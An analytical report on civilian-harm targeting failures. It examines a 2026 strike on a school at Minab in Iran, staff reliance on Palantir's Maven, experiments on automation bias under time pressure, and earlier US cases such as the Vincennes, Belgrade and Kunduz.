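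A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

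If the contracts divide the work that way, Palantir has a good defence against the charge that it supplied the wrong label, but that defence does less to explain why officers thought the system was checking for them. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They might have been able to correct the misunderstanding, but no report shows that they knew about it. Palantir later added a feature that re-examines the underlying intelligence. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not show that the company had agreed to provide one.

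Bloomberg's sources describe staff waiting for a warning from Maven, while CNN's sources describe warnings that were already in the databases. Both accounts could be right if the warnings did not appear in Maven, or if the staff who prepared the list used different screens from the officers who approved it. If the warnings did appear in Maven, misplaced trust in the software is a much weaker explanation, because the officers would have had the information they were waiting for.

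In either case, people approved the target. People had also labelled the site as military years earlier, and there is no public evidence that Maven found the school by itself or ordered the strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. They also said that Claude, which works with Maven to identify points of interest, does not directly create targets.

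Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave more weight to overreliance on AI. They may have learned more by then, or counted overreliance as a kind of human error. They listed several failures, so NDTV's headline, which blames an "AI kill chain" for the strike, goes further than the Bloomberg investigation it summarises. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the strike was still under investigation.

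Correcting the misplaced reliance on Maven would probably not have prevented the strike alone. Without Maven, staff would have taken the same label from the same database, as earlier reviewers apparently did. Preparing the list by hand would have added hours to the process, but the label had already gone uncorrected for years. A few officers might have looked for newer pictures if they had known that Maven was not checking the age of the data. But if CNN's sources are right, the senior officers whose approval mattered already knew the data was old.

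### The civilian-harm team that was not consulted

The civilian-harm teams were a response to earlier strikes that killed civilians. After such strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian deaths, according to Michigan Public (2026). In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The following year, the Biden administration adopted a plan for specialist teams and a central body, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to provide analysis and training.

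Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, a ProPublica investigation, that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war. About 200 people once worked on the mission, including roughly 30 at the centre. Hegseth's cuts removed about 90% of the staff and left fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. The exact number on duty in February 2026 is therefore uncertain.

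Hegseth has said he wants battlefield commanders to operate faster, with fewer bureaucratic constraints. The cuts may have been part of that effort, but they came before the order to prepare the Iranian target list. They were a policy choice by the Pentagon's leadership, which a commander trying to meet the February deadline could not have made.

In May 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of the wider programme. It found that the department had lost or reassigned personnel and stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm, and that a steering committee of senior officials had stopped meeting. Military Times points out that federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate the central body. The review is a named official source that supports the claim that the programme had collapsed, but it does not address whether a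 working programme would have stopped this strike.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials in the inquiry attributed this partly to a staff shortage and partly to a separate decision not to involve the specialists in planning and operations. Restoring the nine lost posts at Central Command would have addressed only the shortage. Even ten people would have struggled with the volume, because at half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for a team of ten and 50 for one person.

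The specialists were one of the few checks that might have brought in information from outside the targeting database. According to Michigan Public, they helped commanders confirm that targets were military, contributed schools and religious sites to no-strike lists, and reported where many civilians were present. Someone who starts with a map of where civilians live and study may notice a school that an analyst checking a list of naval facilities would miss.

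Opinions differ on how much this would have helped. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced total civilian deaths over the previous year, though that claim is not specific to the school. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about Minab.

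A specialist who examined this site with a recent image would probably have recognised the school. It is less certain that a fully staffed team would have examined it, because planners would have had to consult the team and the team would have had to select the site. The programme had operated for more than two years before the cuts without correcting the school's military label, though perhaps only because nobody had asked the specialists to look at targets in Iran.

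## Do people check a machine's advice less carefully when time is short?

People often check a machine's advice less carefully when time is short, but not in every experiment. The studies that compare people with and without a deadline used online volunteers and pathologists. The best-known study of future army officers put everyone under a time limit, so it can't show what effect the limit had.

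Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's correct advice. A hurried reviewer could make either mistake, so it takes experiments to find out which becomes more common when time is short.

### How long it takes to check 37,000 names

Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. At the disputed figure of 20 seconds per person, checking them all would take about 206 hours, so ten analysts working 12-hour shifts would finish in under two days. The same analysts would need about 26 days at five minutes per person, and about 308 days at one hour per person.

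The time available to check each name depends on the number of analysts as well as the deadline. The Israeli target centre reportedly had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on every name and finished in a little over ten days. They had other work, so this schedule was unrealistic, but it shows that commanders partly create the shortage of time when they decide how many people to assign and how many names to pursue.

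Names also arrive over weeks, so the number per day may be a better guide than the total. Ten analysts have 72 minutes for each name if software proposes 100 a day, but only about seven minutes if it proposes 1,000.

More review time helps only if reviewers use it to catch mistakes. If one in ten of the 37,000 names is wrong, the list contains 3,700 mistakes. Reviewers who miss a fifth of them leave 740 wrong names on the list, while reviewers who miss three-fifths leave 2,220.

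### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 at West Point, where the US Army trains officers, Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to targeting. They compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's, going by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, then had either 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test pictures.

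After answering, participants usually received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets showed automation bias, switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). This difference is too large to attribute to chance. The two groups barely differed in algorithm aversion, each rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, by the researchers' count.

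The 3.9% must be a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The cadets saw 1,180 easier pictures, and about 44% of all pictures came with AI advice, which would make roughly 519 trials, almost exactly the number analysed. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The 45% is a poor measure of aversion for the same reason. It counts every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch. Cadets had classified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, so in most of these trials they had probably already given the answer the AI then recommended and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the failures to switch, but these counts don't establish their conclusion that aversion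 was much more common than automation bias.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because every test picture had a time limit and the untimed practice pictures came without advice. The researchers varied the time allowed (10 seconds or 7) as well as how much of the aircraft was visible, but their published comparison is between cadets and civilians, not between the two time limits. The result supports the view that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians of similar age when both are hurried. It does not show whether cadets would resist it better, worse or equally well with an hour to think.

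Training could plausibly explain the cadets' advantage, since West Point teaches all of them about AI. However, the civilians took the survey three years earlier and mostly lived in other countries, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a commander who tells staff a system has passed its tests can expect them to challenge it less, much as Israeli officers said happened after the army approved Lavender.

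The civilians came from a larger 2024 study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in that study followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The larger study used the same time limits, so it can't isolate the effect of time pressure either.

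### Experiments with and without a deadline

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a deadline by giving similar online volunteers the same task with and without one. The volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, each with its own symptoms and treatment rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Volunteers under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. They could still answer after it reached zero, but the researchers considered the pressure fairly strong.

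In one experiment, 316 volunteers worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, each either with a clock or without one. When a machine's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, volunteers without a clock followed wrong or second-best advice 41% of the time, compared with 59% for those with a clock. If the clock had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But each group in this comparison had only about 45 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

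An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Volunteers alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. They followed 56% of the poor advice with the clock and 51% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, which would have made the two kinds of block more alike. They ran the larger experiment to avoid this problem. If soldiers behave the same way, a unit that learns to approve targets in seconds during an emergency may keep the habit afterwards.

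Volunteers relied more on the AI under time pressure, but their overall results were only slightly worse. In the larger experiment, those who saw the advice first took 76 seconds per puzzle without time pressure and 41 with it, and their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. The average score of volunteers who had no advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Hurried volunteers with a fallible AI therefore did better on average than unhurried volunteers without one. A commander short of time could reasonably cite this as a reason to use the software, but it is a poor reason to rely on human review, because hurried volunteers were also less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

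Haduong and Smith found a more uneven effect in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some workers saw no explanation of the AI's advice, others saw highlighted words, and others read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

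The time limit clearly reduced workers' ability to tell good advice from bad only in the group that received written explanations. ChatGPT could produce a fluent explanation for either verdict, so fluency was no sign that the advice was correct. Workers also hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review with the 30-second limit and about 30 seconds without it. One said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

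### Pathologists against the clock

Pathologists resemble targeting analysts more than online volunteers do, because they interpret difficult images for a living. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked a group of 28 pathologists and colleagues to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

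The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, where a participant ignores the AI, to 1, where the participant adopts its figure. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a modest increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of serious mistakes did not rise under time pressure. One kind of genetic test requires a tumour-cell share of at least 25%, so the researchers checked whether participants placed each image on the correct side of that threshold. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

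The AI again made participants' estimates more accurate on average. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, compared with 11.7 and 12.2 with the AI's help. But when they judged which side of the 25% line the percentage fell on, the AI's advice corrected 29 wrong judgments and made 38 correct ones wrong. A decision to strike is also a yes-or-no choice, so a tool that makes analysts' estimates more accurate on average could still lead them to make more wrong decisions.

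Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment further. They found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the participant's own earlier judgment did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced participants relied less on the AI's figure. The analysis covers the same 28 people, so it adds detail to the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it.

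The table puts the main comparisons side by side. "Poor advice" means advice that was wrong or second-best.

| Experiment | What it measured | No time pressure | Time pressure | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | Poor advice followed, advice shown first | 51% | 56% | Easily |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Poor advice followed, advice shown first | 41% | 59% | Unlikely |
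| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people | Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | Unlikely |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people | Correct judgments spoiled by wrong advice | 7% | 7% | No difference |

### Why time pressure sometimes has the opposite effect

Other studies have found effects in both directions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, who were under stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

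Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may explain part of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues also tested volunteers who had to give their own answer first. This group followed poor advice 36% of the time without time pressure and 44% with it, a smaller rise than among those who saw the advice first. They also describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered, then saw the AI's advice and had little time to reconsider. The time limit usually made people rely on the AI less.

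Both results fit what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and hurried people stop sooner. Time pressure should therefore favour whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or the person's own. This interpretation is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

A reviewer working through a target list usually sees a name or a building only after the software has marked it, and so has not formed an earlier opinion. The cadets at West Point answered before they received advice, which probably made them harder to mislead than such a reviewer. The volunteers who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle were in a position closer to the reviewer's. In the larger experiment, their reliance on poor advice rose more under time pressure than that of any other group.

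### How well do volunteers and doctors stand in for targeting staff?

The online volunteers had no training in their task and lost nothing if they gave an alien the wrong medicine. Higher stakes might make targeting staff more careful. Haduong and Smith tested the effect of stakes on a small scale by taking 80 cents from workers for each wrong answer. The workers spent 40% longer on their first decision, but their accuracy hardly changed. The task may have been too hard for extra care to help, so the result is weak evidence about an analyst who could find the answer by looking longer.

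The pathologists had relevant expertise, and most had more than ten years of experience. But the study had only 28 participants, recruited through the researchers' own professional network, and the countdown on each image was artificial. Rosbach and colleagues note that in a real laboratory the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. Targeting staff probably work under similar conditions, since the Israeli officers described demands for more targets, not a time limit on each one. Someone with a backlog can hurry through the easy cases to save time for the hard ones, if they can tell which are which.

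The experiments may also underestimate the problem, because their AI was often wrong. Its advice was poor for two aliens in five and for half the hotel reviews, which gave participants reason to stay alert. Lavender was reportedly wrong about one person in ten. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. That finding fits an Israeli officer's remark that he stopped checking carefully once the system had proved right most of the time.

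Participants in the experiments also had most of the information they needed to check the advice on the screen. A targeting analyst may have to request a new photograph or call another agency, and a deadline of a few minutes can rule out such a check, however careful the analyst is.

These studies also don't test the effects of fatigue. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes and the alien experiments less than 40, whereas the shifts assumed above last 12 hours. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a commander's judgment is a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up. They think an overloaded commander may be justified in handing some tasks to an AI whose workings nobody fully understands, to save judgment for more important decisions. Their argument is philosophical and has no data behind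 it. It is more convincing for sorting incoming reports than for approving targets, where the tired person also has to notice the AI's mistakes.

The cadet experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, which is following wrong advice. It did not test whether people miss a problem because the machine gives no warning. Staff preparing the strikes on Iran reportedly made this second kind of mistake when they expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for similar tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces, who may behave quite differently from 22-year-old students.

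Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that time pressure can make people rely more on advice they see first, but weak evidence of how much more. Applying the rise from 41% to 59% directly to a target list in Gaza or Iran would be a mistake.

These experiments also study individuals, but commanders set the rules that staff work under. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with automation bias in the person using the algorithm. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

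### Why four reviewers may be no better than one

One remedy for careless review is to add more reviewers. If each of four people misses 20% of the wrong names on a target list, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss the same one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. Of 3,700 wrong names, all four would miss about six.

The calculation fails if the reviewers trust the same faulty record, as seems to have happened at Minab. Suppose one wrong target in ten rests on such a record and no reviewer catches it. Each reviewer still misses 20% of wrong targets overall, but half of those are now targets that every reviewer misses. Four reviewers together then miss just over 10% of wrong targets, or about 370 names.

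| Where the misses come from | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each reviewer's own unrelated mistakes | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| Half from a shared record, half unrelated | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Entirely from a shared record | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the second reviewer catches a useful number of mistakes, while the third and fourth catch almost none. All four may miss every target based on the faulty record.

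None of the experiments described here had several people check the same recommendation, so the table is only a calculation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) does provide some evidence about what happens when a person and an AI share a mistake. It used the same 28 pathology staff to study cases in which the participant's first estimate was wrong. When the AI was wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, participants gave its estimate more than twice as much weight as their own first one. When the AI's estimate was far from theirs, they gave the two about equal weight. Agreement from the AI also made them more confident in a wrong answer, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2.

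Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke of doctors who used an AI to judge the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed their minds, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. A targeting officer who already believes a district is full of fighters could react the same way to software trained on lists that his own colleagues compiled.

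In the pathology experiment, time pressure slightly weakened participants' tendency to favour an AI that agreed with them, even though it increased their reliance on the AI overall. Giving reviewers more time may therefore do little to reduce the errors they share with the software. A separate source of information would help more. In the table, two reviewers with unrelated mistakes miss 4% of wrong targets, while four who partly depend on the same record miss 10% and take twice as many working hours.

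## Did militaries cut review under pressure before they had these tools?

American forces cut review under pressure in some of their best-known mistakes. Between 1988 and 2021, they shot down an airliner and bombed an embassy, a hospital and a family's car, and a secret unit in Syria reportedly relabelled its strikes to avoid review. Haste contributed to some of these cases, but the embassy bombing followed weeks of planning. The cases are all American and notorious, so they can show how review fails but not how often it works under pressure.

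### Two attacks made in a hurry

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), established from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft had stayed inside its assigned corridor and had climbed steadily since take-off.

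Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of his guns was out of action.

An operator had briefly picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because his equipment stayed pointed there until he moved it by hand. One officer suggested the contact could be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued the idea. Shortly before Rogers fired, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report to him without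 checking his own console. The large displays Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time.

According to the inquiry, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The crew had too little time to consult anyone outside the ship, but enough to read a number on a screen. Three other people on watch also believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently, in which case their agreement was worth little as a check.

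Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal and gave the adviser a letter of censure. He also found that Rogers had weakened a double check before the battle by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and leaving an inexperienced one in the usual post. Crowe doubted that the altitude was decisive. He held Iran mainly responsible, found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and recommended withdrawing the letter. The defense secretary withdrew it.

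The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' view that the case shows algorithm aversion. Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system collected accurate data but could not identify an aircraft's type, which remained a human judgment. The crew therefore had no correct identification from the system to reject. They did have the correct altitude, but the adviser failed to check it.

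The crew of the AC-130 gunship that attacked the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015, also lacked information that the military already had. The hospital's staff had supplied its correct coordinates, and it was on the no-strike list. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew did not have ready access to that list during the attack. They were looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched its description.

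The mission was urgent because American and Afghan troops on the ground had asked for support. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes earlier than planned, without adequate preparation, and that one of its communications systems failed on the way. The crew could then neither send updates nor receive them from several headquarters. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that the crew had also come under missile fire early in the mission. The early departure explains why the crew was poorly briefed, and the equipment failure helps to explain why nobody gave them the missing information during the flight.

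Hospital staff began calling American officials 11 minutes after the firing started. The military says the message took another 19 minutes to reach someone who understood it and stopped the attack. Doctors Without Borders says the attack lasted more than an hour, according to Texas Public Radio. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The official finding was human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that General Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, also cited the stress of combat and announced that the military had disciplined 16 people. The commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of the 16 had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that the errors were unintentional and did not amount to a war crime.

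In the U.S. military's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the approving authority narrowed the investigators' draft by striking out several general findings as unrelated to the "proximate cause" of the strike. An inquiry limited to immediate causes is more likely to find haste on the day of the strike than habits that formed months earlier.

### Weeks of planning and the wrong building

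On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. China at first rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Congress what had gone wrong (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

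An intelligence officer had the agency's street address but needed coordinates. None of the three available maps marked the agency, so the officer estimated its position using a method soldiers learn for locating distant points on land. The method gives only an approximate position and is unsuitable for aiming bombs. The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so reviewers at the military's European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

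The comparison with protected places failed separately, because American databases still placed the embassy at an address about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. US officials had visited the new building and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had updated the databases. The reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. Staff noticed a sports facility near the target, and planners timed the attack for midnight so that the facility would be empty.

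An officer who had no part in choosing the target came close to stopping the attack. He remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away from the marked building and called the task force in Naples three days before the bombing. He then found information that supported his doubts, but left for training before passing it on. When he returned on May 7, he learned that the attack was due that night. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the aircraft was on its way. Officers in Europe recalled understanding him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

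The official account blamed the method used to locate the building, the databases, and the failure of review to catch either error. Tenet refused to offer "stretched resources or time pressures" as an excuse. At the hearing, Congressman Julian Dixon distinguished a pilot's split-second mistake under fire from a mistake made over weeks of planning. Tenet did acknowledge a slower kind of pressure, saying that agencies had for years diverted staff from maintaining databases to supporting current operations. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had raised the state of the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing.

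The Belgrade case closely resembles Minab. In both, someone had recorded a building's true use or location, but the information never reached the database that reviewers relied on. After Belgrade, the intelligence agencies introduced procedures for making critical database updates quickly, but these evidently did not prevent the same failure in Iran.

### How rules weaken without anyone deciding to drop them

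Scott Snook, a former army officer, studied an accident in April 1994 in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), he explained how an organisation can gradually lose a safeguard, a process he called "practical drift".

Practical drift begins with rules written for the worst case. These rules seem cumbersome in ordinary times, so each unit adapts them to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, had become used to entering the no-fly zone before fighters had swept it for hostile aircraft, although the written order required the sweep first. Such habits cause little trouble while units work separately. But each unit assumes that the others still follow the written rules, and people can die if the units suddenly have to depend on one another.

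The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to treat a warning sign as acceptable. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. After each safe return they judged the damage tolerable, and new damage then caused alarm only if it looked worse than what they had already accepted.

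In a case of practical drift, an investigator should find a gap between the written procedure and daily practice. Normalization of deviance can happen even when people follow the formal procedure, with its meetings and signatures, because they have changed their idea of what is safe. Sudden haste should look different from both, since people take the shortcut only during the emergency.

By that test, the attacks on Flight 655 and the Kunduz hospital fit the haste explanation best. Neither haste nor drift explains the Belgrade bombing well. The CIA had no written procedures for the officers who assembled targets, so those officers had none to drift from. The neglect of the databases was gradual, but Tenet had identified the neglect as a problem before the bombing, so it is a poor example of people coming to see a fault as normal.

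### Talon Anvil and the Kabul strike

The clearest candidate for drift is Talon Anvil, a secret cell that chose targets in the war against the Islamic State in Syria. The New York Times reporter Dave Philipps said in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that about 20 people, drawn mainly from the Army's Delta Force, ordered perhaps 80% or 90% of the strikes. They normally had to watch a target for signs of civilians and then ask a commander for approval, and the commander might have a lawyer beside him. They could skip these steps in self-defence.

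According to Philipps, the commander too often refused or told the cell to wait, so its members began to describe most of their strikes as self-defence. He gave the example of a strike on the village of Karama in March 2017, a week before allied Syrian forces were due to advance. The cell wanted to use every weapon on its drones that day. Others on the mission saw no movement at a suspected command centre and wanted to watch it for a couple of hours. The cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on it, and video then showed women and children stumbling out. The team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. Central Command told the reporters that the incident had not happened.

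Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who directed air strikes, disputes this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He writes that a senior officer always approved strikes or delegated the authority to a subordinate commander. The rules of self-defence also cover partner forces and imminent attacks, so a column of gun trucks may be a lawful target even when it is miles away. In his view, the slower procedure was not designed for forces already in combat.

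Bryant is right that distance alone does not determine whether a strike was self-defence. But his argument does not explain the Karama strike if the building was as quiet as Philipps's sources say. Bryant also cites a 2018 Pentagon review, which found that delegating authority to approve strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". That finding concerns who could approve a strike, whereas the main allegation is that the cell mislabelled strikes to avoid seeking approval. Checking the allegation would require the classified files, which should show what threat the cell recorded for each strike.

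No published official finding covers all of the cell's work. General Michael Garrett reviewed a 2019 strike that the cell ordered at Baghuz, and concluded in 2022 that the strike had not violated the rules of engagement or the law of war. The New York Times had reported that the strike killed dozens of civilians and that the military hid it from public view.

If Philipps's sources are right, the cell's behaviour fits practical drift, because an exception for emergencies became the usual route. The cell also acted more deliberately than Snook's account requires, since it knew the rule and looked for a way around it. Larry Lewis, who examined civilian casualties for the Pentagon, found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated in Syria, as would be expected from drift. But heavier fighting in towns could also have raised it. Staff rotation is another possible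 cause. Philipps reported that members rotated after about three months and that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters, perhaps because a new team had just arrived.

The Kabul drone strike on August 29, 2021, came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. Officers feared another attack and believed a white car was carrying explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and led the Biden administration to create its civilian-harm teams.

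The threat was urgent, but the military had watched the car for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and reported that November that nobody had broken the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and breakdowns in communication. He also found that a child was visible on video about two minutes before the launch, though he said an observer could easily miss the child. The officers had time to test their theory about the car but seem to have spent much of that time gathering support for it. Drift and a sudden lack of time don't explain this well, although fear of another bombing probably made the theory harder to doubt.

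| Case | Time before the strike | Information or objection that did not stop it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | About 7 minutes | Correct altitude on the ship's consoles | Sudden haste |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Weeks | A report giving the embassy's address | Neither |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Departure 69 minutes early | The hospital's entry on the no-strike list | Sudden haste, with equipment failure |
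| Talon Anvil, Karama strike, 2017 | Others wanted a couple of hours more | Colleagues' wish to keep watching | Gradual drift, if the reports are right |
| Kabul, 2021 | About 8 hours | A child on the video | Neither |

### What the earlier cases leave for AI to explain

Most of the errors blamed on AI targeting have precedents here. Reviewers at Belgrade relied on the same faulty data, as reviewers apparently did at Minab. The Belgrade reviewers also took the lack of a warning in the target file as a sign that the location was accurate, much as some staff later expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Talon Anvil reportedly avoided slow approval without software that proposed targets. Maven reached the field in December 2017, so Talon Anvil's last years are not a clean comparison, but the Karama strike came nine months earlier.

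The number of targets is more likely to be what has changed. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the 1999 hearing that the campaign against Yugoslavia had attacked more than 900 targets, or about 12 a day over 78 days. The White House's figure for Iran in 2026 works out at about 340 a day. The same number of reviewers working the same hours would have roughly a thirtieth as much time for each target.

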